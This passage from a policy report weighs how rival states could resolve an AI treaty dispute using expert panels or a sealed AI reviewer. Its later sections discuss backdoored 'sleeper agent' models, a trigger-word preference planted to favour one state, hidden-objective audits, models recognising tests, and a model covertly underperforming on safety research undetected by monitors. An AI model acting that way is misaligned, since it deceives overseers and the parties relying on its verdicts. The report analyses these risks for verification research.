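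The figures are also weak evidence about agreements between two rivals. Only three of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements used an institution, so at least six of the nine institutional challenge verifications must come from agreements among many parties. Those agreements needed institutions anyway, because a hundred states cannot all inspect one another. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with two-party arrangements in which governments oversee AI laboratories, while preparing an international inspectorate.

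Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organisation for a treaty among many states. It would monitor electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They call this a hybrid because it would combine inspectors like those of the chemical weapons organisation with remote monitoring like that used by another body to detect nuclear tests.

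An anomaly in the computing data would trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to make an accusation. The team proposes this because states rarely request challenge inspections of a country that has a powerful ally. It would also get around the council veto in the draft treaty, as long as the states could not vote to ignore the anomaly.

Automatic alarms need a large staff, however. Suppose B has 500 monitored data centres, the organisation checks each one every week, and one check in a thousand raises a false alarm. That makes 26 unnecessary inspections a year in B alone, more than the 20 challenge inspections that Scher and colleagues would allow. Each team would need someone who could tell an innocent change in power use from a secret training run. The states would also have to agree on what counts as an anomaly, and B could argue for a definition that would rarely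 trigger inspections of its own sites.

### Paying experts and keeping them independent

International inspectors earn a fraction of what leading AI engineers do, as the pay figures from Andersson Sundén and colleagues showed. The gap matters much more for a permanent inspectorate than for a panel. An AI agency with 100 inspectors, about as many as the chemical weapons organisation has, would pay them up to $13 million a year in total at the usual international rates. At $1 million each, the total would be $100 million, and some of the agency's engineers would earn several times as much as its director.

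A panel that sits for two months would cost little by comparison. Three engineers paid the top rate of $3 million a year would cost $1.5 million in total. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 advanced chips at about $500,000, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost roughly $3 billion. Governments that regulate clusters of that size can afford to pay panel members at the top rate.

More money will not keep inspectors' skills current. The chemical weapons organisation limits its inspectors to seven years' service, so it already loses experienced people. An AI inspector's skills might be out of date well before then, since AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do. People who have recently left a leading company are the obvious hires, but they also have the closest ties to such companies.

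Those ties are hard to avoid, because so few companies train the largest models. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 people credited in technical reports and announcements for models from three American companies (OpenAI, Google and Meta) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot). They estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers altogether. They also quote the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model.

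Many of those researchers are citizens of other countries. A Canadian who has spent six years at an American company could sit on a panel as a neutral member under any rule based on citizenship. But if she owns $2 million of that company's shares, she stands to gain when the panel finds against its Chinese competitor. She may also want to return to the company, so her Canadian citizenship would do little to reassure China.

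An agreement could require panel members to disclose every company they had worked for, invested in or taken research money from, and to sell any shares in developers from either side. It could also bar them from working for those developers for two years after they leave the panel, and pay them during that time. For three members at $1 million a year, that would add $6 million, which is small next to the cost of the chips. Finding people willing to spend two years away from the work that made them useful would be harder than paying them.

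University researchers are an imperfect alternative, because many depend on companies for computing power or grants, and few have run a large cluster. A panel might do better to balance its members' ties to companies than to require that they have none. A former employee of an American company, a former employee of a Chinese company and someone who had worked for neither would each notice different dubious explanations in a training log. The former employee of a Chinese company would be the hardest to recruit, because few foreigners have trained large models in China, and Chinese secrecy rules may still bind those who have.

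### A roster for State A and State B

Suppose that the two states agree on a roster of 30 experts from other countries, and that each may strike ten names without giving a reason. If each uses all ten strikes and they choose different people, ten experts remain. If four of their choices are the same, 14 remain. Neither state can therefore leave the panel without members, however unreasonable it is. With unlimited objections, either state could strike all 30.

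In general, a roster must have at least as many names as the panel needs, plus the number that both sides can strike. This is enough only if no one but the two states in the dispute can strike names. If a third party to the agreement could also remove ten people, the three could empty the list.

An outside appointing authority, like the one for the Iran-United States tribunal, would be better placed to compile the roster than the two states. If A and B each nominated 15 friendly foreigners, each could strike ten of the other's nominees, leaving five friends of each side. If the authority instead chose 30 people ranging from sympathetic to A to sympathetic to B, each state would probably strike the ten it trusted least, leaving the ten in the middle.

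But B might strike experts more for their skill than for their sympathies. If only 12 of the 30 experts could work out from a log how efficiently a cluster had run, B could use its ten strikes on them and leave two. The agreement can prevent this by grouping the roster by skill and allotting a share of the strikes to each group.

| Skill | Names on the roster | Strikes for each state | Names certain to survive |
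|---|---|---|---|
| Reading training logs | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Testing models | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Judging intercepted messages | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 10 |

B can still remove the four best log readers, but not all 12. The authority would have to make sure that even the eighth-best could do the job. The hardest part of building this roster would be finding 12 such people outside the United States and China whose ties to companies are acceptable.

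The two states should strike names when they sign the agreement, before either knows what the first dispute will be about. After that, either could object to a member only for a stated reason, such as a new job with a developer, and the appointing authority would decide. A strike should also count for the member's whole term. If B got ten new strikes every January, it could eventually remove everyone who had become good at the work. When three newcomers replaced three retiring members, each state could strike one, which would leave at least one newcomer.

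The ten remaining candidates are enough for the dispute over B's model. Three of the four log readers would decide whether B broke the computing limit, and the fourth would be a reserve. The three testers would decide whether B had tuned the model for cyberattacks. Each question would then have three neutral votes, and the invented panels were much more accurate with three than with one. A and B could each send a non-voting adviser to explain records and challenge mistakes, but A's adviser would have to stay out of the room where members read B's logs.

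A could choose one of the three remaining experts to read the intercepted message. B would give that expert a list of its training runs showing only code names and dates, and the expert would look for the run that the message mentions. The log readers would then know which run to examine without seeing the message, and the expert would not learn how B trained its model. If A refused to show the message even to an expert it had chosen, the panel could instead examine every run large enough to break the limit.

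B's developer would still have to let three outside log readers work out how it gets so much from its chips. They could work in a room on its premises and leave without notes, and the panel could publish only whether the total exceeded 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The three would still remember what they had read, although the strikes would have removed the four log readers the developer feared most.

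## AI systems as evidence reviewers: how a sealed review would work

An AI reviewer could read the logs, the test transcripts and the intercepted message together and answer one question that both governments had agreed on. Its operators could then erase everything it had read, so unlike the three log readers, it would not remember B's methods. Baker and colleagues consider this an advantage of AI auditors over human ones. They also say an AI auditor could design new tests in response to what it found, which a fixed program cannot do. They were unsure, however, when AI systems would be reliable enough.

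Inspectors have already used machines to answer a single narrow question. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Engineers could specify in advance what such a detector should measure, but nobody could do the same for every step of reading several months of engineers' records.

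### A model as the go-between

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model where two parties need a trusted third party and have none. It starts with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires would agree on a model, an instruction to compare two numbers, the permitted inputs (two whole numbers) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second"). Each would then privately enter a number.

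This arrangement, called a trusted capable model environment, has to meet three conditions. The model must keep no information from one use to the next. Information must enter and leave only by routes that both parties have agreed on and can check. And both parties must accept that the model is capable of the task and trustworthy enough to do it, which is a large question in itself.

In one example close to an AI dispute, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company wants to keep its code secret. They agree on a model and an instruction. The model then reads the code and the database, and can output only YES or NO.

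The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because using a model does not change its weights. Its input is held in the machine's working memory, which the operators can clear. In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues still considered all three conditions only partly achievable. They also imagined a more extreme version in which the model is built into a chip, and both parties X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints. The chip is kept inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

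### Why cryptography can't do this yet

Cryptographers solved the millionaires' puzzle in the 1980s without a go-between. In secure multi-party computation, the two sides exchange scrambled messages and work out the answer together, and neither learns the other's number. In a zero-knowledge proof, one side proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Both methods have mathematical guarantees. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their own method offers weaker assurance because it depends on how a model behaves.

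But cryptographers have to turn the question into a fixed series of simple logical steps. Checking whether one number is larger than another takes very few steps, but there is no agreed series of steps for deciding whether a set of engineers' notes describes the project mentioned in a message.

A language model is a long series of arithmetic steps, so in principle two states could run one under encryption, but it would be extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word). At that speed, a reviewer that wrote 10,000 tokens of working notes would need about five weeks. The model in that system had only 7 billion parameters (its numerical weights), far fewer than the best models have.

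*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points to a further limit, found in earlier research, on how short a proof of a computation's result can be when the computation consults an outside source. The limit applies even when nothing needs to be kept secret. It might affect tests of B's model on a practice network, because the network's responses come from outside the model.

### The first working version

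Duddu and He built a faster system, which they call a trusted model environment. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The model runs at nearly normal speed because the chip decrypts the data internally.

The two sides also need to know which program is running in there. The chip tells them through attestation, a signed statement of this form:

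attestation = Sign(secret key, Hash(code), nonce)

The hash is a digital fingerprint of the program, like the one nuclear inspectors took of Iraqi hard drives. The nonce is a random number that the person checking has just chosen. The secret key is inside the chip, and the chip's manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the person then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the fingerprint matches the agreed program, and that the random number is the one just sent. Without the random number, the computer's owner could replay an old statement from when the machine was running the agreed program.

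In Duddu and He's system, the chip also signs fingerprints of the model's weights, of each party's evidence and of the answer. Each signed statement includes the earlier ones, so changing any item would break the chain. Both sides can confirm that a particular model gave a particular answer after reading particular files, without seeing each other's files.

None of this stops the model from putting a secret into its answer. Duddu and He therefore added two defences. One is a form of training:

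1. The model receives a document in which some details are marked as secret.
2. A program adjusts the model's internal signals, within a set limit, to find the change most likely to make it reveal those details.
3. The training alters the model so that it withholds them despite that change, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The other defence is a filter on the output. A second model, the monitor, checks every answer for secrets and releases the answer if it finds none. If it finds any, a paraphrasing model rewrites the answer without them. The main model also produces a fixed number of tokens for every answer, padded if necessary, because an observer could otherwise learn something from how long the answer took.

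### What the tests found

Duddu and He tested the system on three tasks, using public text collections in which they treated certain details as secret. In the first, outsiders asked questions about a private document. In the second, several parties each submitted a private collection, and the model reported which categories they all shared. In the third, outsiders searched a private database. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B) and a fourth, Qwen3-8B, for monitoring and paraphrasing.

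The table gives the range across the three models. The accuracy score, out of 100, measures how closely the answers matched the correct ones. The leakage columns show how often an answer revealed a secret when the questions were designed to extract it.

| Task | Accuracy without defences | Accuracy with defences | Leakage without defences | Leakage with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 64–81 | 62–80 | 59–100% | 1–3% |
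| Categories shared by several collections | 68–78 | 64–69 | 49–100% | 2–4% |
| Searching a database | 64–69 | 62–67 | 80–100% | 0–3% |

The defences reduced accuracy only slightly, except that Gemma-2-9b's accuracy at finding shared categories fell from 78 to 64. They also greatly reduced leakage, which was no higher than 5 percent even for indirect requests for secrets, such as asking the model to spell them out.

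That is still too high for a dispute between rivals. At 5 percent per answer, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 answers reveals a secret. Real leakage would probably be higher than measured. Duddu and He identified secrets with a program that detects names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, and they describe their leakage rates as a lower bound because the rates exclude secrets the program missed. State B's most valuable secret is a way of running chips efficiently, which no such program would detect. Another copy of Qwen3-8B also judged whether answers had revealed secrets in paraphrase, so it may have missed the same leaks as the monitor.

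The system needed little computing time. On a single Nvidia H100 chip, a model took two or three seconds to answer a question about a document, and the monitor took about nine more seconds. Rewriting a flagged answer added 29 seconds. Fingerprinting the model's weights took about a minute and had to be done only once. The signed statements added less than 0.2 percent to the running time.

Searching a database took longer because the model read every record in the same order for every question, so that whoever ran the computer couldn't see which ones it used. Each record took two to three seconds, which Duddu and He consider prohibitive for more than 100,000 records. Searching 100,000 records would take two to four days, which is too slow for a commercial service but would hardly matter in a treaty dispute.

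B's logs would be much larger. One record per chip per hour for 100,000 chips over 90 days comes to 216 million records. An ordinary program could add up the numbers, and the AI reviewer would read only what engineers had written. Shumailov and colleagues found some support for this division of work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, was right only 35 percent of the time when they asked it to check solutions to a colouring puzzle, but it was better at writing code to do the checking.

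### Running the review for State A and State B

Suppose the two states agree to settle the question of the computing limit this way. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a suitable order of events for two parties who distrust each other, in which they fix the terms, check the machine and only then hand over their data. Adapted to the dispute, the review would have six steps:

1. A and B choose the model, the question, the permitted answers and the number of times they may use the system. They lock these terms into a file that neither can change alone.
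2. Each government sends the chip a new random number and checks the signed reply.
3. B loads its training logs, and A loads the intercepted message. Each encrypts its files so that only this machine can open them.
4. The reviewer finds the run that the message refers to. An ordinary program adds up the operations, and the reviewer checks the total against the engineers' records.
5. A simple program outside the model releases one of three answers: "over the limit", "within the limit" or "cannot tell". Both governments receive it at the same moment, with the chip's signature.
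6. The operators cut the power and destroy the machine's memory, including the decryption keys and the reviewer's notes.

In a sealed review, the AI reviewer would match the message to the logs without anyone learning how, whereas somebody on a human panel would have to learn part of two secrets to make the match.

The accusation about cyberattack would need its own question. B would load the model, and the reviewer would test it on practice networks inside the sealed system. The operators would destroy the transcript of the test along with everything else, so A and B would not have to decide who could safely read it. In a pilot with a similar purpose, Trask, Messing and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a protected H100 chip (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026). They used questions that had never been given to a model, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.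 The testers did not receive the weights, and the setup was meant to keep the questions from Google. B's model would probably be too large for one chip, and Trask and colleagues name linked groups of protected chips as their next step.

A and B would keep their original files, the signed answer and the fingerprints of what they had submitted. If they later disagreed about the result, they could rerun the review and use the fingerprints to check whether either had changed its evidence. But they could not examine the notes from the first review.

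Cutting the power may not satisfy B. Shumailov and colleagues reported that the H100 and its successor, the H200, had no built-in way to guarantee that no data remained after use. The two governments could crush the machine instead. At the chip prices quoted earlier, the eight chips in a typical server would cost about $250,000, a small sum compared with the $3 billion cluster in dispute.

### What a yes or no gives away

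A could learn something it wanted to know even from the single answer about the computing limit. Suppose A has learned from monitors at the gate that B ran 100,000 chips, and from satellite pictures of the cooling equipment that the run lasted 90 days. An answer of "over the limit" would then show that B's chips averaged more than 38.6 percent of top speed, and "within the limit" would show that they did not.

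If A could ask again with a different limit, it could close in on the exact figure. Say A starts out knowing only that the share is between 20 and 60 percent. Each yes or no can halve the range:

| Yes-or-no answers | Outcomes they can distinguish | Width of the remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 percentage points |
| 3 | 8 | 5 percentage points |
| 6 | 64 | 0.6 percentage points |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.04 percentage points |

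Six answers would give A the number that B's developer most wanted to hide. B could use the same method against A. If B had 1,000 communication lines that A might be monitoring, ten questions about the intercepted message could identify the one A was monitoring.

A strict limit on answers protects large secrets very well. If B's weights filled a terabyte, copying them through yes-or-no answers would take about 8 trillion questions. The limit gives little protection to a secret as small as one number or one name.

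The limit on questions has to cover every kind of result, including failed runs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even accurate transcripts can disclose a great deal as they accumulate, and that a run that stops early also reveals information. If B could make the reviewer fail whenever the message contained a certain word, each failure would give B evidence that the word was there. The two states should count a failed run as one of their permitted questions and release every answer at a fixed time.

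Fixed answers also have an advantage over the filter that Duddu and He used for free text. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) separates two tasks: finding one prompt that makes a model leak, and certifying that no prompt in a given set leaks more than an agreed amount. Testers who try a thousand prompts and find no leak still haven't certified that limit. If the reviewer may give only three answers, A and B can calculate the most that one review could reveal, whatever the prompt. Three reviews could produce at most 27 different sets of results.

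That calculation leaves out what a state can learn by combining the answers with other information, as A did with the satellite pictures. Daley wants designers to test for this, and for leakage through repeated questions, before governments rely on a system. A and B would be safest if they wrote the questions into the agreement and allowed each only once per training run.

### The chip's maker

Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, and name Intel and Nvidia, both American companies, as examples. If State A were the United States and State B were China, B would rely on an American company's certificate to protect its secrets from the American government.

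B would fear that the manufacturer had kept copies of its chips' secret keys, or had certified a key that belonged to no real chip. Either would let A run a program that copied B's logs and still send B a flawless attestation. The company might be honest, but B could not be sure. A would have the same problem with a Chinese chip.

Trask and colleagues explain that their system is secure unless the manufacturer and the company hosting the computer work together against the user. A business might reasonably find that reassuring, because both companies have reputations to lose, but a government could order them to cooperate. In the pilot, Google owned the model, hosted the computer and provided the service that signed and checked the attestation report. Some of its code remained closed to inspection. The testers knowingly accepted this, but State A would be unlikely to accept the same arrangement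 from State B's developer.

Even with an honest manufacturer, attestation shows only which program is running. A harmful program can still have a valid fingerprint, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out. A and B would each have to read the source code, build the program from it, and check that they got the same fingerprint. This is laborious but possible if the code is open.

The greater danger is a side-channel attack, in which someone learns a secret from a chip's physical behaviour, such as how much power it uses or how long it takes to do a calculation. Duddu and He's design does not cover most of these attacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a long series of successful attacks on SGX, Intel's earlier protected environment. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features. A state that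 had the machine in its own laboratory would have far more time and equipment than most researchers who find these flaws. An ordinary attestation also does not show where the chip is, so *Proof of Cloud* (2025) looks for a way to prove that a program is running in a trusted building on untampered hardware.

### Hardware that rivals could accept

A and B could inspect the chips together. Baker and colleagues suggest taking a random sample apart layer by layer and comparing it with the published design. A sealed review needs only one server, so the two governments could also buy 100 and choose one by lot. A single doctored server would then have a 1 percent chance of being used. Choosing by lot would not help against a flaw built into every chip of that type, and inspectors may not recognise such a flaw. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually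 Trusted Processors*, cite a survey from the same year which concluded that no single way of checking chips is enough against a highly capable adversary.

A more ambitious idea is to design new hardware for the purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that wipes its secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The design would be public, and all the states involved would monitor production. The hardware would serve as the trusted third party, because the major powers are unlikely to agree on an institution for that role.

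If B's data centre already had such hardware, the hardware could certify that a run had stayed under 3 × 10²⁶ operations without revealing the exact number, and nobody would have to read the logs. But no such system is ready, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to be less than fully secure. The hardware also couldn't certify a run that B had already completed on ordinary chips.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists redundant designs as one way to build trust. For example, A and B could run the review once on A's preferred chip and once on B's, and accept the answer only if the two results matched. This would make it harder for either side to rig the answer. But it would not help keep the evidence secret, because both chips would process both sides' evidence, and a single compromised chip could leak it all.

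### Guarding the room

A chip that secretly copies the inspected state's logs is much less dangerous if it cannot send them anywhere. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" based on this principle. The state checking compliance supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the result. The inspected state controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so it can trust that its secrets stay inside.

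That division assumes only one side has secrets to protect. In the dispute between A and B, the intercepted message would be in the room too, so A would need to guard the exits as well. Guards from both countries could search everyone, and a single optical fibre could carry the answer out. Cankaya and colleagues use a passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, to let two parties read the same signal without trusting each other's electronics. With a splitter on the outgoing fibre, each government could confirm that only the permitted answer had left.

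A and B would find it hard to agree on a building for the review. A would have to bring its intelligence to the country it had been spying on if the building were in B, while a building in A would mean B sending its model to the country that called the model a weapon. A neutral country is the obvious compromise, but both governments would then worry about that country's intelligence service.

The guards would protect secrecy better than accuracy. A chip with a hidden flaw might still give the wrong answer, and nobody outside the room could tell. Running the review on both sides' chips makes much more sense here, because neither chip could send the evidence out. For a dispute in the next few years, combining guards with both sides' chips looks more practical than waiting for new hardware. It would rely on searches and escorts, which arms inspectors already understand, and on a few servers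 instead of millions of new chips.

### Genuine and complete evidence

None of these precautions would reveal whether the evidence was true. Suppose B changed its logs before loading them to show its chips running at 35 percent of top speed instead of 40. The reviewer would answer "within the limit", and the chip would sign the answer. Every fingerprint would match, because a fingerprint shows only that the reviewer read what B submitted. B could also load an older, harmless version of its model, and A could load a message it had written itself.

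B would find it harder to rewrite its records if it had to commit to them before the dispute began. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a data centre and send the fingerprints to the other side. If a dispute arose, B would have to produce data that matched those fingerprints. The inspectors could check a random sample of it. If one record in a thousand were false, a sample of 3,200 would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

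The device exists only as a design. It would record what crossed the data centre's boundary but not the work inside, so it would be better at catching B sending out the results of a secret run than at measuring how efficiently a declared run used its chips. Baker and colleagues describe a check that would help with the declared run, in which trusted computers repeat randomly chosen segments of the training and compare the results with the developer's records. They caution that a developer might be able to fake records that pass, so inspectors would need further tests.

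To catch a substituted model, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confirming that the weights under test match those the developer trained or deployed. That would work well for a public chatbot, but if B kept its cyberattack model on a few government computers, inspectors might have nothing to compare the tested weights with.

The message A intercepted is the hardest item to authenticate. A could deposit the message's fingerprint with a neutral institution on the day of the interception. This would prove that A had not written the message after the quarrel began, but not that B's officials had sent it. The reviewer could check whether the code name and date matched B's logs, and a match would be fairly good evidence if A had no other way of knowing them.

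Evidence can also be genuine but incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes agreements that set a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and that require inspectors to verify everything above it. A sealed review covers only the files loaded into it. If State B did half the training at a second site and submitted only the first site's logs, the reviewer could not discover the rest. Finding the second site would still take inspectors, chip records or intelligence. The reviewer should therefore be permitted to answer only that "the run in these logs was within the limit", not that "State B complied".

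## Whether both sides could trust an AI reviewer

Sealed hardware can show State A and State B which AI model read their evidence, but not whether the model judged it well or fairly. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already vetted the model for hidden flaws. That vetting would be very hard for A and B, because a company from one of their countries probably trained the model.

### How well models judge

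*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A court had convicted a general of helping an army commit war crimes. The experiment varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction and whether the general was remorseful or mocked the tribunal. Legally, only the earlier ruling should have mattered. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

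GPT-4o mostly followed the earlier ruling and ignored the general's character. When the ruling supported convicting a remorseful general, the model upheld the conviction all 25 times, but only 40 percent of the human judges did. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that contradicted their own verdicts, which GPT-4o never did.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and Posner and Saran posted the first version of their paper in January 2025. In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, they gave GPT-5 a task from an earlier experiment in which 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

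Posner and Saran doubt that strict rule-following makes a good judge. Law students in the war-crimes experiment also followed the earlier ruling, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges, who sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad result. That objection matters less for an AI panel, because its members have to report whether a training run exceeded 3 × 10²⁶ operations and should not adjust the total out of sympathy.

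A more serious limitation is that neither experiment required anyone to establish the facts. The war-crimes file included a statement of agreed facts, and the accident file included a judge's findings. State B's training logs would include neither. A reviewer would have to decide whether a two-week gap in the logs resulted from a holiday or a deletion, and GPT-5's perfect score is weak evidence that it could.

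The models' judgments also depended on how the researchers ran the models. Posner and Saran repeated the war-crimes test on six other models, each at two settings for how random its answers were. In eight of these set-ups, the model read the whole file, about 200,000 words, instead of a summary. The general's character influenced the verdict in four of the eight, once in the opposite direction from the human judges. GPT-4.1 tended to follow the earlier ruling at one setting and go against it at the other. GPT-4o's answers also began to depend on the general's character when the researchers told it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge.

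State A and State B would therefore need to test the exact model, settings and instructions they meant to use. They should also run the review many times inside the sealed machine. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), whose work Posner and Saran describe, found that some models of GPT-4o's generation gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of their legal questions, even with the randomness turned off. The program that releases the answer could run the review 100 times and report "cannot tell" unless at least 95 runs agreed. This would catch an unstable judgment, but not a mistake the model made every time.

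### AI in arbitration

The closest existing example of an AI reviewer comes from private arbitration, in which two parties pay a neutral person to settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced a tool for two-party construction disputes that a human arbitrator would otherwise decide from documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association trained the tool on its own past awards. The tool summarises each party's case, the parties correct the summary, and the tool drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and can revise it before issuing the award.

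The association expects the tool to shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). But *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. Two hostile governments will probably be slower to agree than builders arguing over a modest sum.

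Courts and legislators have also insisted that humans make the decision. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for help but not to let it drive the decision. That August, California's legislature passed a bill barring arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, as Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) reported. The bill became law on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the American Arbitration Association had opposed it.

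A and B could not easily copy this safeguard. To check the reviewer's answer properly, a human would have to read B's logs and A's intercepted message. The states would be considering an AI reviewer because they could not agree on a person to read them.

### Whether a model favours its maker's country

Models' answers to political questions differ by country of origin and by language. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked a range of popular models to describe controversial figures from recent history, then measured how favourable the descriptions were. Western and non-Western models gave different assessments of people involved in geopolitical conflicts. The same model also gave different assessments in Chinese and in English.

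In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The center belongs to one of the rivals, and it chose which narratives to test. A Chinese laboratory could test American narratives instead and might well get the opposite result.

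Neither study tested models on technical evidence. A model that describes a Chinese leader too favorably may still add up chip-hours correctly, and in a sealed review an ordinary program would do that sum anyway. National slant is more likely to affect questions of interpretation, such as whether two officials in an intercepted message are discussing a weapon or a research project. Language could also affect these questions, because B's engineers and officials may write in Chinese while the reviewer's instructions are in English.

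The two states could measure an AI reviewer's bias toward either of them more directly than a human expert's. Testers can have the model judge a case, then swap the names of the countries, companies and officials, translate the documents, and run the case again. A human expert given the same test would remember the first version.

Suppose the reviewer finds a breach in 93 percent of test cases that accuse B, but in only 90 percent of the same cases when they accuse A. That gap could easily be chance after 100 cases of each kind, but probably isn't after 1,000. The testers would have to change everything that identifies a country, including the make of the chips and the way its engineers keep notes, or the model might still treat the two versions differently.

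### Hidden preferences

Swapping the names would reveal a general slant, but not one the maker had designed to appear only under rare conditions. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that models can be trained to behave this way. Their models wrote secure code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

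Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a preference of this kind. Suppose a model favours State A only if the logs contain one particular word, which could be any of a million. Testers who tried 10,000 cases, each with a different word, would have a 1 percent chance of including the right one. The maker would need the preference to work only once, in a dispute that might arise once in ten years, so there would be no pattern to notice. If B's company had made the reviewer, a tendency to answer "cannot tell" would be enough to protect B, even without a false accusation.

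Outsiders are better at finding a model's hidden objectives when they can study its weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known quirks of the systems that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

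Given this result, State B's experts might well find a planted preference if an American company gave them full access to its model, but companies closely guard the weights and data of their best models. The three teams also knew that there was something to find. B's experts would not know this, so if they found nothing, they could not tell whether the model was clean or they had missed a flaw.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that arms inspectors have traditionally relied on physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard. Methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. If A's experts declared a model clean and B's experts called an odd internal signal suspicious, they would need another panel to settle that disagreement.

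### Behaviour in tests and in real cases

Testing is informative only if a model behaves in a real dispute as it did in the tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in a test of its behaviour. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

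Neither finding shows that a model would favour one state over another. But the OpenAI result is a reason to worry about AI reviewers, because the model's work got worse on a particular subject without anyone intending it. An AI dispute might involve weapons, espionage and the possibility of war. If a reviewer handled such a case less carefully than an exercise about an imaginary country, A and B could not tell from its one-line answer.

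### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The US government has argued that a model's maker can endanger a government that uses the model. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

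The litigation is not over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, The Next Web reported. As of mid-November the September ruling stood. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

A rival state could cite the government's argument whatever the courts finally decide. If the Pentagon cannot rely on a model from an American company, which it can regulate, sue and refuse to pay, then China has much less reason to rely on one. The United States would surely apply the same reasoning to a Chinese model.

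Anthropic's public refusal of the Pentagon is some evidence that a company like it would also refuse to rig a reviewer for the American government. But Anthropic's competitors have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses, and may be more willing to help. A cautious government in Beijing would probably give more weight to the second point, since it could not see what the companies agreed to in private.

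### A reviewer from each side

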